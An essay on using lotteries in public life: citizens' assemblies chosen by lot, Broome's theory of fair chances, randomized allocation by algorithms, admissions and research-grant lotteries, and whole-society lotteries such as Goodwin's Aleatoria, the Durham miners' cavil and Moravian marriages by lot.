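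Lafont and Urbinati also think a lottery is a poor substitute for the equality of voting, because each voter has a say in every election. Few people in a large country would ever be chosen by lot, which supports their view. Suppose a country of 50 million adults has twenty of Guerrero's legislatures, which together take in 2,000 new members a year. Over sixty years of adult life, a person's chance of ever serving would be about one in 400. The Athenians could rule in turn because their city was small.

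Guerrero can answer that the power to vote officials out is of little use if voters can't tell what those officials did. He can also point to Athens, which had other ways of holding officials to account, such as audits. But audits are much better at catching theft than at catching foolish policies. Landemore has a stronger answer to the complaint about blind obedience, since the public can overrule the assembly in her system. But this returns the final decision to voters who haven't studied the question.

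The objections seem decisive against replacing every election with a lottery, at least in a large country, but much weaker against an assembly that shares power with elected bodies or referendums. French opinion fits that conclusion. We Demain's *Assemblées citoyennes* reports a May 2025 survey of 2,500 people in which 67% thought it good that citizens take part in such assemblies, but only 12% wanted the assemblies' proposals to become law directly. Another 36% preferred a referendum, and 23% preferred sending the proposals to Parliament. More than half of those who distrusted assemblies called them a scam that lets politicians stall.

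Delannoi and colleagues suggest giving people chosen by lot a different job. They think such people are most useful as impartial guardians of the political system, who might, for example, write and enforce ethics rules for legislators without making policy for everybody else.

### Permanent assemblies in 2025 and 2026

The best-studied permanent assembly is in Ostbelgien, the small German-speaking part of Belgium, whose parliament created it by law in 2019. A Citizens' Council picks topics and follows up on results, and separate assemblies study one topic each. In the original design, described in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Shortcut 7 The Ostbelgien Model*, the council has 24 members, who are drawn from past assemblies and serve for 18 months, and each assembly has 25 to 50 people. According to *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens’ Assemblies* (Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues, 2024), the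 assemblies only advise, but politicians must either carry out a recommendation or formally justify refusing.

Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* reports that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in whole or in modified form. The first assembly, on care, made 14 recommendations, and seven had an effect, leading for instance to a scholarship scheme for nursing students and to relatives' councils in care homes. Mehr Demokratie campaigns for such assemblies, so its account may be somewhat favourable. The count also doesn't show what parliament would have done anyway.

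Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, who have observed the project since its conception, report in *The Ostbelgien Model* (2025) that early recommendations were often too vague to turn into law or asked for things that already existed to some degree. Organisers responded by encouraging members to explain their reasons, so that lawmakers could act on an idea even if its wording didn't work. Parliament also dropped a requirement that topics from the public have 100 signatures, because few proposals reached that number. It now requires at least one topic to come from its own leadership. That may make the advice more useful, but Velghe and colleagues recommend watching how much control parliament takes over the agenda. Follow-up is slow. The council chose migrant integration as a topic in January 2023, and parliament's committee discussed the draft report on implementation in February 2025, according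 to Mehr Demokratie's *You can never do enough for integration*.

Elsewhere the record is more mixed. Swissinfo reports that Brussels and Wallonia have started no new deliberative committees since 2024, although the law still provides for them. Right-wing parties, now the largest force in both regions, consider the committees too expensive. A separate climate assembly did meet in 2025. In 2026 Geneva cancelled an assembly on democracy shortly before it was due to begin, after a thousand people had registered. Germany's federal government closed its citizen participation unit in 2025, but the country still holds about 50 local processes a year.

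The Paris city council created a standing citizens' assembly in 2021. 20 Minutes' *Voici le fruit de la nouvelle « Assemblée citoyenne » à Paris* (2023) describes its first proposals, on street rules, reading and home renovation. The council adopted them, but a conservative councillor dismissed the whole initiative as a publicity exercise.

Temporary assemblies also continue. A French convention of 150 people on public finances opened on 27 November 2026 and will make proposals but not vote on the budget, according to Libnanews' *Finances publiques*. It is the first convention that the advisory chamber running it has called on its own initiative, and some politicians were demanding the chamber's abolition at the time, according to Boursorama's *Finances publiques*. An EU panel of about 150 people gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy after a three-month process, according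 to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

The results of even the most famous example, France's climate convention, are hard to judge. Slugger O'Toole's *What a genuine citizens’ assembly needs* (2026) says that France implemented roughly 58% of the convention's 149 proposals in full or in part. Swissinfo says the authorities implemented only a very small number. The difference probably depends largely on whether a weakened version of a proposal counts as implemented. President Macron had promised to pass the proposals on unfiltered, and his retreat from that promise may have increased distrust.

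The political scientist Julien Vrydagh told Swissinfo that assemblies always depend on the goodwill of politicians, and suggested giving the assemblies a veto over bills. None of the assemblies described here has a veto, so we can't learn from them how people chosen by lot would use binding power.

### If an AI drafts the policy

AI so far has only a small part in assemblies chosen by lot. Researchers in Finland and the United States are exploring whether it can help moderate them, work that Dean calls "still embryonic". If an AI system could draft a housing law and forecast its effects on rents and homelessness better than any committee, Landemore's argument from diverse thinking would lose much of its force, because the system would already have found the solutions a varied group might find.

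The members could still judge how much a gain for tenants should count against a loss for owners. A forecast doesn't settle that. An AI might, however, also learn to predict what a representative group would conclude after months of study. If we want assemblies only in order to discover considered public opinion, an accurate prediction would do the same job more cheaply. (Whether anyone could check its accuracy without convening real assemblies is another matter.)

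Even with AI predictions, people still have to hold office to set the system's goals, approve its drafts and stop it if necessary. If elections or appointments fill those posts, ambitious people can plan to hold them, and companies can cultivate the likely winners. If the posts are filled by lot for short terms, nobody, including the people who built the system, can count on holding that power next year. The lottery keeps appointments out of anyone's control, which Dowlen traces to the blind break, and this remains true however good the AI's drafts become.

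The two purposes require different kinds of assembly. An assembly valued for its judgement should be large, with careful quotas and plenty of time to learn. An assembly meant to keep anyone from counting on power needs an unpredictable draw and very short terms. It should probably also summon members the way courts summon jurors, because a group that wants control can urge its supporters to volunteer. Organisers with a good predictor could also estimate how the panel would vote under different quotas and choose the set that suits them, while still drawing members at random. Fixing the quotas before anyone knows who has volunteered would make that harder.

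Both kinds of assembly could fail by approving whatever the AI proposes. Today's members already depend on whoever chooses their experts, which in the French finance convention is a committee of fourteen. Members who rely on an AI for the draft, the forecast and the answers to their questions would depend on it far more, and real power would lie with whoever instructs the system. A rival system that criticises each draft could help, as could a rule that the old law stays in force unless the members approve the new one. Refusing a draft takes less expertise than writing one, so a veto is probably the most realistic power to give people chosen by lot, provided that their refusal actually stops the policy.

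## Giving out scarce goods by lottery

When a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it, both may have an equal claim to it. A lottery is a natural way to choose between them. But as predictions improve, a good optimizer would nearly always find one patient's claim slightly stronger. The philosopher John Broome argues for holding a lottery even then, for a reason that doesn't depend on anyone being biased or ignorant.

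### Claims and chances

Broome set out his theory in the paper *Fairness* (1990). Suppose the two patients are a surgeon and a retired clerk. The surgeon might go on to save other people, which is a reason to give her the kidney but doesn't show that she is owed it. Only something like her own need for it gives her a claim. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) apply this theory to algorithms in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They note that desert and merit can also ground claims, and that some claims arise only when there is something to hand out. For example, the best engineer in town has no claim to a job at a company with no vacancies.

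A patient's claim to a kidney still counts when another patient's claim is stronger. The clerk needs the kidney just as much even if the surgeon's claim outweighs his, and a hospital that simply picks the surgeon acts as if the clerk's claim counted for nothing. Claims differ in this way from benefits and rights. If the hospital only added up benefits, it would pick the larger total and owe the loser no further explanation. If one patient had a right to the kidney, that would settle the matter.

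For Broome, fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If three people have claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on a fund of $180, they should get $90, $60 and $30. This standard only compares people with each other. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that fairness is perfect if equal claimants all get the same amount, even if that amount is nothing. Throwing away a kidney would therefore be perfectly fair to two patients with equal claims to it. It would also be a waste, so Broome needs reasons other than fairness to rule it out.

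A hospital can't divide a kidney in proportion to claims, but it can divide the chance of getting it that way. Broome calls a chance a "surrogate satisfaction" of a claim, the next best thing to the good itself. The three claims above, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, add up to 1.8, and dividing each by that total gives chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

Broome's argument for giving weaker claims some chance starts from equal claims, where he thinks fairness requires equal chances. If the hospital then found that the clerk's claim was slightly weaker than the surgeon's, it would be strange if his fair chance fell from 1/2 to zero. This argument makes lotteries relevant even to an optimizer whose rankings never produce a tie.

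A skeptic may doubt that a chance satisfies anything, since the loser gets nothing. One could also hold that fairness in the outcome always takes priority over fairness in the chances, which would again confine lotteries to ties. Broome's argument won't persuade people who hold either view, because it assumes that chances matter to fairness.

Critics also object that nobody can work out the weights. The hospital would have to combine factors such as pain, years of life and time on the waiting list into a single number to say that one claim is three times as strong as another. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin replies that this does not count against Broome's account of what fairness requires. That seems right, because people can have good reason to aim at a standard they can only approximate. Jain and colleagues add that any method of allocation has the same difficulty, including one that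 only adds up benefits.

Chances also cannot always be proportional to claims when there are several goods. With two kidneys and claims of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, exact proportions would give the first patient a 120% chance. Jain and colleagues avoid this by drawing one winner at a time and recalculating the chances among those who remain. Drawing twice from claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 gives overall chances of 85%, 73% and 42%, which keeps the order of the claims but not their proportions.

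### When a weak claim beats a strong one

Brad Hooker (2005), in *Fairness*, argues against the weighted lottery with a case of very unequal claims. One patient will die without a medicine, and another will only lose a finger. If the second patient wins the medicine in a weighted lottery, Hooker thinks something greatly unfair has happened.

Giving the weaker claim only a small chance doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the claims are 0.99 and 0.01. The dying patient then loses one draw in a hundred, and over a thousand such cases about ten people die so that someone else can keep a finger. Adding more people with weak claims can make it worse. If one person with a claim of 0.9 faces eighteen people with claims of 0.1, the total is 2.7 and her chance is only one in three, although her claim is nine times as strong as any of theirs.

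Broome can say that fairness is one consideration among several and that saving a life outweighs it. On that view, the hospital should skip the lottery and accept a little unfairness. But Hooker objects that the weak claimant's victory would itself be unfair, and many people will share that intuition.

Wintein and Heilmann think this objection defeats weighted lotteries except where their use is quite limited. They propose dividing indivisible goods without a draw, using the methods by which parliaments turn vote shares into whole numbers of seats. These methods are most useful when there are many units. With a single kidney, most of them would give it to the strongest claimant.

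Jain and colleagues restrict the lottery to people near the cut-off. Suppose 400 people apply for 100 places. The organisers rank them by strength of claim, accept the top 50, reject the bottom 250, and draw the other 50 places among the 100 in between. Each of those 100 has a chance of about one half, slightly higher for those with stronger claims.

This answers Hooker's objection, because nobody with a very weak claim can displace somebody with a very strong one. But it gives up part of Broome's argument, because the applicant ranked 150th has a chance of nearly one half and the applicant ranked 151st has none, although their claims may be almost equally strong.

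### When claims are predictions

The hospital in the example above knew how strong each claim was, but algorithms usually have to estimate this from data. Jain and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is a separate reason to randomize. A program that always selects the people with the strongest predicted claims treats its predictions as more certain than they are, and the people whose claims it underestimates lose out.

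A prediction can be wrong because the data leave out what matters about a person or contain few people like her. It can also depend on an arbitrary choice between models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular applicant. In a standard US census dataset, the recorded features of 95% of people match those of both someone with a high income and someone with a low one, so no model that uses only those features could classify everyone correctly.

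Jain and colleagues tested their design on Swiss unemployment records from 2003. They imagined an office that could help a quarter of the unemployed and wanted to reach those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. They trained three kinds of model on people who had received no help, so they could check each prediction against what happened. In this group, 44% stayed unemployed for a year or more.

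When the office chose the people with the highest predictions, an average of 63.3% of places went to people who stayed unemployed that long. When it gave only half the places to the top predictions and filled the rest by lottery among people near the cut-off, as in the example with 400 applicants, the figure fell by 0.8 percentage points, or about one more mistake per 100 places. With a lottery among everyone, the figure would have been about 44%, so the partial lottery kept nearly all of the models' advantage over chance.

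They also tried using the lottery for the people whose predictions were least stable. They trained each model 11 times on random halves of the data. People whom all 11 versions placed in the top quarter got help outright. Those whom only some versions placed there entered a draw, weighted by the number of versions that did. For one kind of model, a random forest, the loss was 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 points when the same number of places and people went into a draw near the cut-off.

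These losses are encouragingly small, but they measure only whether the help reached people who would have stayed unemployed, not whether a training course would have helped those people more than others. Jain and colleagues suggest that the utility lost by using a lottery may sometimes be illusory, because the predictions were uncertain anyway. That can't fully explain the Swiss result, since they measured the 0.8 points against real outcomes, so it is better to call the loss small than to say there was none.

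Better predictions would weaken the argument from uncertainty, because there would be fewer mistakes to spread around. They wouldn't affect Broome's argument about claims. (Neither argument supports drawing lots for criminal verdicts. Jain and colleagues point out that a defendant's guilt doesn't depend on a comparison with other defendants.)

### The same people rejected everywhere

A mistake does more harm when every institution makes it about the same person. If one employer underrates an applicant for a silly reason, she can apply elsewhere. Creel, who worked on the Swiss test, had argued earlier with the legal scholar Deborah Hellman that arbitrary decisions become a serious moral problem when many institutions use the same algorithm, because it can then shut a person out of a whole field. Researchers call this shared use of an algorithm algorithmic monoculture. According to Jain and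 colleagues, over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, use the hiring vendor HireVue. Those companies may not all use the same model, but their decisions could still be correlated.

The systemic exclusion rate is the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects. Suppose three employers each interview 100 of the same 400 applicants. If all three use the same ranking, they interview the same 100 people and the rate is 75%. If each draws 100 names at random from all 400, an applicant misses out on all three with probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, so the rate falls to about 42%.

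Under the partial lottery, the top 50 always get interviews and the bottom 250 never do. Each of the 100 in the middle has about a one-in-eight chance of losing all three draws, so roughly 12 of them get no interview. In total, about 262 of the 400 people, or 66%, get none. Adding more employers would barely help, because 250 people have no chance with any of them.

Jain and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 imaginary people and decision-makers who each saw the true claims with a small error. When most claims were near the average and there were more than two decision-makers, the best partial lotteries reduced the exclusion rate by over 20% and expected utility by about 2%. Because these figures come from invented claims, they shouldn't be compared directly with the 0.8 points from Switzerland. On the Swiss data, too, exclusion fell by much more than utility did.

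Exclusion can also build up. If a training course makes someone a stronger candidate for the next course, a tiny difference at the start can grow until the person who just missed out can't catch up. A lottery at the first stage keeps the same slight disadvantage from deciding every round, though winners can still pull ahead.

How much a lottery helps depends on the good. It helps less with jobs than with interviews, because a person can attend three interviews but usually holds only one full-time job, so employers who want the same applicant will eventually move down the list. A single system that made the decisions for all three employers could do better than a lottery. By giving nobody more than one of the 300 interviews, it could reach 300 of the 400 applicants and cut the share without an interview to 25%. Lotteries are most useful against exclusion when separate institutions use similar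 software and don't coordinate.

Human inconsistency would be a poor substitute for a lottery. Judges disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions, so their mistakes vary more than those of a shared algorithm. But Jain and colleagues note that prejudice can still concentrate the bad outcomes on the same groups.

### Sandel's lottery of the qualified

Michael Sandel returned to luck and humility in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020), this time writing about success instead of genes. He argues that people who win a competition on merit come to believe their success is all their own doing. The losers then seem to deserve their failure, and many feel humiliated and resentful.

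One of Sandel's remedies is an admissions lottery. Harvard and Stanford each receive about 40,000 applications for 2,000 places, and he told Times Higher Education that most of the applicants "could do the work and do it well". He would have the universities reject those who couldn't and draw names from the rest. If 25,000 applicants to one of the universities qualified, each would have an 8% chance of a place.

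*Why the ideal of meritocracy only deepens inequality*, published in Maclean's, gives two reasons for using a lottery in admissions. The first is the belief that no admissions office can make fine judgements about what 18-year-olds will go on to achieve. The second is to remind both admitted and rejected students how much of life depends on luck. An AI system that predicted achievement accurately would undermine the first reason but not the second.

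Luck already affects university admissions, for instance through the family an applicant is born into. *Why Michael Sandel Thinks Universities Should Change Their Admissions Models*, from the Kenan Institute for Ethics, describes a talk at Duke University in which Sandel argued that a draw makes luck visible and spreads it more evenly. He also hopes a draw would relieve the "wounded winners", his name for privileged teenagers who burn out competing for a place. Once they had qualified for the draw, extra prizes and activities would not improve their chances.

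A demanding threshold for entering an admissions lottery would let the winners take pride in having qualified. Applicants who fail to qualify can't blame bad luck in the draw, so rejection may hurt them more than it does now. A low threshold reduces both problems but raises the risk of admitting students who struggle.

Sandel told The Irish Times, in *Why admission to college should be decided by lottery, not points*, that an admissions lottery "is not a panacea". One reason is that a lottery makes little difference at a university with room for most qualified applicants. *Meritocracy and Its Discontents*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, argues that Sandel describes American meritocracy as it looks from Harvard, which admits fewer than one applicant in twenty, and that it looks very different from a public university in California.

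Sandel also expects the change to help poorer applicants, because it would remove preferences for the children of alumni and the advantage of costly activities. Whether it would help them depends on who clears the threshold. Researchers have simulated a national US lottery using survey data on students who were in ninth grade in 2009. They set a minimum score on the SAT (a standardized admissions test), minimum school grades, or both. The table compares those who would have qualified with the students actually enrolled at highly selective colleges.

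| Group | Enrolled at highly selective colleges | SAT of at least 1040 | Higher grade minimum | Higher minimums for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 44% | 49% | 64% | 52% |
| Black students | 5% | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Latino students | 17% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Family income up to $35,000 | 16% | 14% | 14% | 9% |
| Family income above $115,000 | 51% | 31% | 30% | 36% |

The lottery reduces the share of students from rich families, but most of the places those students lose go to students from families in the middle. The poorest students gain nothing and, with both minimums, lose nearly half their share. The researchers ran 1,000 draws for each design, because a single year's class can differ from the pool. In some draws, the share of Black students fell below 2%.

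The simulation put everyone who met the minimum into the draw, whether or not they would have applied. It also compared the lottery with admissions from before 2023, when the US Supreme Court ended the use of race as a factor, so the present system would probably compare less well. The researchers found that reserving places by income made the class more economically diverse. That suggests a designer who wants both humility and access should combine the draw with quotas. (Dutch medical schools have used weighted lotteries for real.)

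A lottery could humble winners whoever they were, so these figures don't undermine that aim. Public opinion may be a bigger obstacle. In an older survey of 2,100 American adults, 83% rejected admissions lotteries. At Duke, the lawyer Danielle Sassoon agreed with several of Sandel's criticisms of admissions but wouldn't give up on meritocracy. She described how her grandfather, a refugee, had worked his way up from the factory floor to manager.

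### Research grants

Research funders have gone further than universities in using lotteries. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders that have drawn lots to choose from proposals above a quality threshold. Others, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, fund the best proposals outright, reject the worst and draw lots for those in between.

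*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reviews good evidence that funding panels can't rank proposals reliably near the cut-off. In an Australian competition with 2,705 applications and 620 grants, researchers estimated that, with different reviewers, 59% of the funded proposals would sometimes have lost and only 9% of all applications would have won every time. In a study of 6,873 US heart and lung grants, panel rankings were almost useless for predicting which ones would produce a highly cited paper. Given one grant that produced such a paper and one that didn't, the ranking would have favoured the first about 52% of the time.

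Such studies usually cover only funded projects, because nobody sees what the rejected ones would have achieved. This makes panels look worse than they are. If a swimming coach accepts only the fastest children, their trial times may not predict which of them will win later races, but those times could still have been a good reason to turn the slowest away.

#### The British Academy's draw

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used a threshold lottery for its small grants of £10,000 since 2022. Its fellows check each application against a quality standard, which about 60% pass, and a random draw decides which of those receive grants. The academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from around 600 to over 1,100 in the latest round. The share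 of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%.

Most of that rise probably came from a shift in who applied. These researchers made up 13% of applicants before the change and 19% afterwards. Their share of awards rose only slightly relative to their share of applications, from about 85% of it to 89%. Since the draw can't favour anyone, the remaining gap must come from the quality check or from luck. The lottery may have attracted people who had thought it pointless to apply, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

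Applicants seem to accept lotteries as long as reviewers screen the proposals first. Wang cites a New Zealand survey in which applicants favoured randomization by about two to one, and another in which scientists rejected purely random funding but accepted random selection after peer review. The British Academy's chief executive reported greater acceptance among rejected applicants, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). The academy, as a funder, has an obvious interest in saying so, but losing a draw plausibly hurts less than being rejected by a panel.

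Someone who loses a draw for a research grant has no reason to think her proposal was bad, so she might as well resubmit it, and assessors must then read it again. Under a new rule in the British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027*, unsuccessful applicants must wait at least one full round before resubmitting the same proposal.

The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years were too few to see what the research achieved. A lottery is unusually good for measuring the effect of funding because winners and losers differ only by chance, as in a randomized medical trial. HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, took part in the first study to use a New Zealand grant lottery this way. The study followed 88 people for an average of 3.8 years. The results didn't show whether the funding had affected their research output, which is unsurprising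 with so few people.

#### Do scores still mean something below the line?

If scores near the cut-off carried no information, a funder would lose nothing by ignoring them. One piece of evidence points that way. Wang reports that when extra US government money let the heart and lung institute fund 165 projects that had missed the cut-off, those projects received about as many citations per dollar as 458 projects that had met it.

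Wang's own study suggests the opposite. It uses 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024 by ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Authors usually publish rejected papers elsewhere, so Wang could count their later citations. He supposed that the conference could accept 10% more papers than it had, and compared ways of choosing them. The papers with the highest average scores did better in citations than papers chosen by lottery. They also did better, by 7.75 percentile points, than papers chosen by a rule modelled on the "golden ticket", which lets one enthusiastic reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The golden-ticket rule did about as well as the lottery.

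This is the best evidence here against ignoring scores, but it doesn't refute the case for the lotteries that funders hold. Wang's draw included every rejected paper, even hopeless ones, while funders draw only among proposals that reviewers consider good enough. Citations are also a poor measure of unconventional work that takes years to catch on, and finished papers are probably easier to judge than proposals.

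A draw that ignores scores also breaks a principle that *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* calls "ex post validity". The principle is that a funder shouldn't reject a proposal while funding a clearly weaker one. Broome would accept a weaker claimant winning, but his argument applies less well to grants than to kidneys. A funder pays for research mainly because of what it will do for other people, and it isn't obvious that applicants are owed the money. Doubts about ranking and the panel time saved are better reasons for a grant lottery.

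Even then, a tiny difference in score can decide whether a proposal enters the draw, though the lottery was supposed to make such differences matter less. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) describe eight proposals competing for two awards. The best wins outright, two others share a draw for the second award, and the next one down has no chance. If a single reviewer raises that proposal's score by one point, it joins the draw and its chance rises from zero to one third. Using real reviews from two conferences and the Swiss funder, they found that a one-point change in one review could shift an applicant's chance by more than 0.3.

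One solution is to let chances rise steadily with scores. In an example with four candidates and two awards, each candidate's chance is 0.6 less than twice her score, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one. The weakest candidate has no chance, a score of 0.4 gives a 20% chance, a score of 0.7 gives 80%, and the strongest candidate is certain to receive an award.

This design uses the information Wang found in the scores, and it suits kidneys and jobs as well as grants. Like Broome's weighted lottery, it still gives a slightly weaker claim some chance, and like the partial lottery of Jain and colleagues, it gives a very weak claim no chance against a very strong one. It is a little harder to explain than drawing names from a hat, and the designer must decide how steeply the chances should rise. If she makes them rise faster whenever predictions improve, the lottery will shrink until the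 optimizer simply chooses the best.

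## Building randomness into lives and whole societies

Some writers have imagined societies in which a draw decides what work people do, where they live or whom they marry, and a few communities have tried this. Such draws are harder to defend than a single allocation because people build their plans around their work, home and marriage. A patient who loses a draw for a kidney, by contrast, still has the job, home and family she had before.

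### Goodwin's total social lottery

The most thorough proposal comes from the political theorist Barbara Goodwin (1992), in *Justice by Lottery*. Her book opens with a story set in Aleatoria, a future Britain of 200 million people. The narrator, Fortunata Smith, has drawn a five-year ticket to do public relations for the government. Her last two tickets made her a plumber and a community worker. Veselá (2009), in *¿Justicia por lotería?*, goes through the country's "total social lottery" in detail:

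| What people draw | How it works | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | A new ticket every five years | Trained specialists keep their jobs for life, apart from short spells of ordinary work |
| Political office | Five-year terms | Nobody serves twice |
| Income and housing | A new package every five years, unrelated to how well people work | Everyone also gets food, schooling, health care and two household robots |
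| Scarce luxuries | A separate draw | |
| Having a child | The winner has both a right and a duty to have one | |
| Punishment | Offenders draw a ticket that sets the severity | Repeat offenders enter a harsher draw, which can end in execution |

Goodwin defends all this on grounds of justice. In passages that *Rotation; The Stabilizer of Random Selection* (2020) quotes, she points out that not everyone can live in Chelsea, an expensive part of London, at the same time. If homes go to the talented or the rich, some people can never hope to live there, whereas a repeated draw would give them a chance. She wants everyone to enjoy every sort of position for part of their lives and to do a fair share of the unpleasant work. According to Veselá, Goodwin also assumes that people have broadly similar abilities, needs and desires, so that most could do most jobs.

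A working life of 45 years contains only nine draws, too few to even out people's luck. If one housing package in ten is luxurious, about 39% of people (0.9 to the ninth power) will never get one. If half the packages are poor, about 46% of people will draw three poor ones in a row, which together last fifteen years. Aleatoria therefore uses "blocking", which stops anyone from drawing the same ticket twice. Goodwin also suggests that nobody should draw a bad ticket more than twice in a row.

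Goodwin wants people to get a fair share of good and bad over a lifetime, and blocking brings them closer to it. Veselá thinks blocking betrays the idea, because a true believer in the lottery would leave bad luck alone. That would be a good objection if Goodwin valued chance for its own sake.

A more serious difficulty is that taking turns would bring them closer still. If ten families each move along one house every five years, after fifty years they have all lived in the same ten houses, without any draw. Goodwin recommends combining rotation with lotteries, and says that the lottery adds surprise and risk, which she believes people want. The lottery is also practical, because nobody can do thousands of jobs in nine turns, and a draw settles which nine each person gets without giving an official the power to decide. Most of the case from justice supports rotation equally well, so the case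 for chance in Aleatoria depends on a taste for surprise and a distrust of officials.

### Planning, skill and incentives

Goodwin herself lists nine objections to lotteries, which *Advantages and Disadvantages of Sortition* (2020) reproduces. They include the charges that lotteries ignore need and merit, expose people to great risk, and reduce their control over their own destiny.

The loss of control matters most for long projects. A farmer who plants an orchard in the fourth year of her ticket will probably never pick the fruit. Aleatoria's history offers some evidence on this point, though it is invented. The country once planned a lottery for sexual partners but dropped the idea because people would miss emotional stability and slip away to see former partners they had fallen in love with. People also still choose their friends, clubs and churches freely. If they need stability in love,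 they plausibly need some in their work and among their neighbours too.

Aleatoria exempts specialists because their work requires skill, and it selects and trains them from a young age. Veselá asks who decides which jobs count as skilled, and notes that anyone who qualifies escapes the risk of spending five years in the mines or clearing toxic waste. Ambitious people would therefore compete to become specialists, and the country would have an elite again.

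Aleatoria also has an incentive problem, because income doesn't depend on work. It punishes the "notoriously lazy" by giving them the minimum package. Somebody has to judge who is lazy, and Veselá complains that the story never explains how, or how anyone decides what counts as a basic need or a bad job. A society that draws lots for almost everything still needs people to make these judgements, and they gain power because chance decides so much else.

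The story's treatment of consent is also unsettling, because the government held a referendum after months of propaganda and gave everyone who disagreed a compulsory exit visa. *Barbara Goodwin’s Justice By Lottery*, a post on the blog Equality by Lot, therefore reads Aleatoria as a dystopia. Goodwin describes it as a utopian device for bringing the idea to life, and her recommendations for real societies are milder. She says they should first secure everyone's basic needs and fill specialized jobs properly, then use lotteries or rotation for ordinary jobs and scarce luxuries.

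### The Durham miners' draw

Until well into the twentieth century, coal miners in County Durham, in north-east England, were reassigned by lottery every three months to the places where they dug coal. *Who gets the prize* (Boyle, 2005) describes this draw, known as the "cavil". Employers paid by the ton, and some seams were much easier to work than others, so earnings could vary by more than 30% in either direction.

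Some of the drawbacks were ones that critics of Aleatoria would predict. Men lost time moving their tools and learning the peculiarities of a new place. Towards the end of a quarter, the less scrupulous let their places fall into disrepair because they were unlikely to draw them again. Output figures from one mine suggest that the disruption reduced production by about six days' worth a year, and the miners lost the pay for it. Families worried before each draw. The strongest workers also gave up the chance to hold the best seams permanently.

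The miners kept the cavil anyway, and in 1927 their union published the rules for one colliery as a booklet. In South Wales, where managers assigned the places, industrial relations were noticeably worse. Boyle suggests the cavil was one reason for the difference, though the two coalfields probably differed in other ways.

Six days is about 2% of a working year of 300 days, which suggests that frequent reshuffling can take up little working time. But the cavil was much narrower than Goodwin's lottery. Every man in it was already a miner, so the draw wasted little training. Pay still depended on output, so hard work still earned more. The cavil randomized the quality of the coal seam, which no miner had earned, for only three months at a time.

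### When the lottery covers everything

The Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges took the opposite course in his 1941 story "The Lottery in Babylon", which extends a lottery until it covers everything. According to a summary by EBSCO, the lottery starts with modest cash prizes and attracts little interest. The organisers then add fines, one for every thirty winning numbers, and people begin to despise anyone too timid to play. Some losers refuse to pay, so the organisers replace fines with jail sentences. When the poor riot because they can't afford tickets, participation becomes free and compulsory. A winner may now rise to the top of the Company, the body that runs both the lottery and Babylon.

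From then on the Company works in secret. One draw may condemn a man to death, and further draws may decide who kills him or whether to pardon him instead. Other draws require trivial acts, such as adding a grain of sand to a beach. By the end, some Babylonians think the Company disappeared centuries ago and others think it never existed. The narrator reports the view that whether the Company exists makes no difference, since Babylon is an endless game of chance.

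We can tell a lottery from ordinary luck because we know which matters it decides, what the chances are and when the draw takes place. A Babylonian who breaks his leg on the stairs cannot find out whether a draw caused the fall, so a secret lottery over everything would feel the same to him as no lottery.

Secrecy is bad for a designer who wants fairness, because nobody can check that the chances are equal, and an official who ruins an enemy can blame the draw. It might appeal to a designer who wants people to experience the unbidden, since nobody would think a committee had arranged their luck, but the committee would still exist and would have to deceive everyone.

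Daston compares Borges's story with the political philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing what place in society they will have. In both cases everyone faces the same chances, although Rawls wants to reduce the influence of chance and Borges imagines increasing it. Every man in Babylon has been both a governor and a slave, which makes the society nightmarish but fair. The main difference is that Rawls cares about people's chances at the start of life, while the lottery keeps reassigning the Babylonians until they die.

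If Daston is right, fairness can't tell a designer how much chance to include. She rejects both extremes, full control and pure chance, and thinks people need to debate which lots nobody should have to draw and which ones are bearable for the sake of experience. Aleatoria gives a partial answer with its guaranteed food and health care. (Its answer is hard to admire as a whole, since a repeat offender can still draw the death penalty.)

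### Marriages by lot among the Moravians

The Moravians, a Protestant church that took its modern form in the German village of Herrnhut in the 1720s, drew lots when deciding on marriages during much of the eighteenth century. In the closed settlements they founded in Europe and America, such as Bethlehem in Pennsylvania and Salem in North Carolina, unmarried men and women lived in separate houses and had little contact.

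The lot acted as a veto on matches that people had already suggested. A man who wanted to marry went to the elders, and either he or they suggested a woman. The elders then prayed and drew a slip of paper. In a common form, there were three slips: one for yes, one for no, and a blank that meant the time was not right. After a yes, the elders put the proposal to the woman, who could refuse. After a no, the man could suggest somebody else. If the three slips were equally likely, two proposals in three failed at the first attempt, however well suited the couple were.

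The Moravians had a strong reason to accept the answer they drew, because they believed it came from Christ. A secular designer who copied the procedure would not have that reason.

In *Gambling with God*, the historian Elisabeth Sommer (1998) connects the lot's decline with younger members' growing belief in their own right to decide. Couples who married without the lot had to leave the congregation, so settlements were losing some of their young people. American congregations pressed for a change, and in 1818 a general synod, the church's governing assembly, stopped requiring the lot for their ordinary members. Ministers and missionaries had to use it for longer. That exception makes sense if accepting the lot depended on faith, because the church could expect more faith from its clergy.

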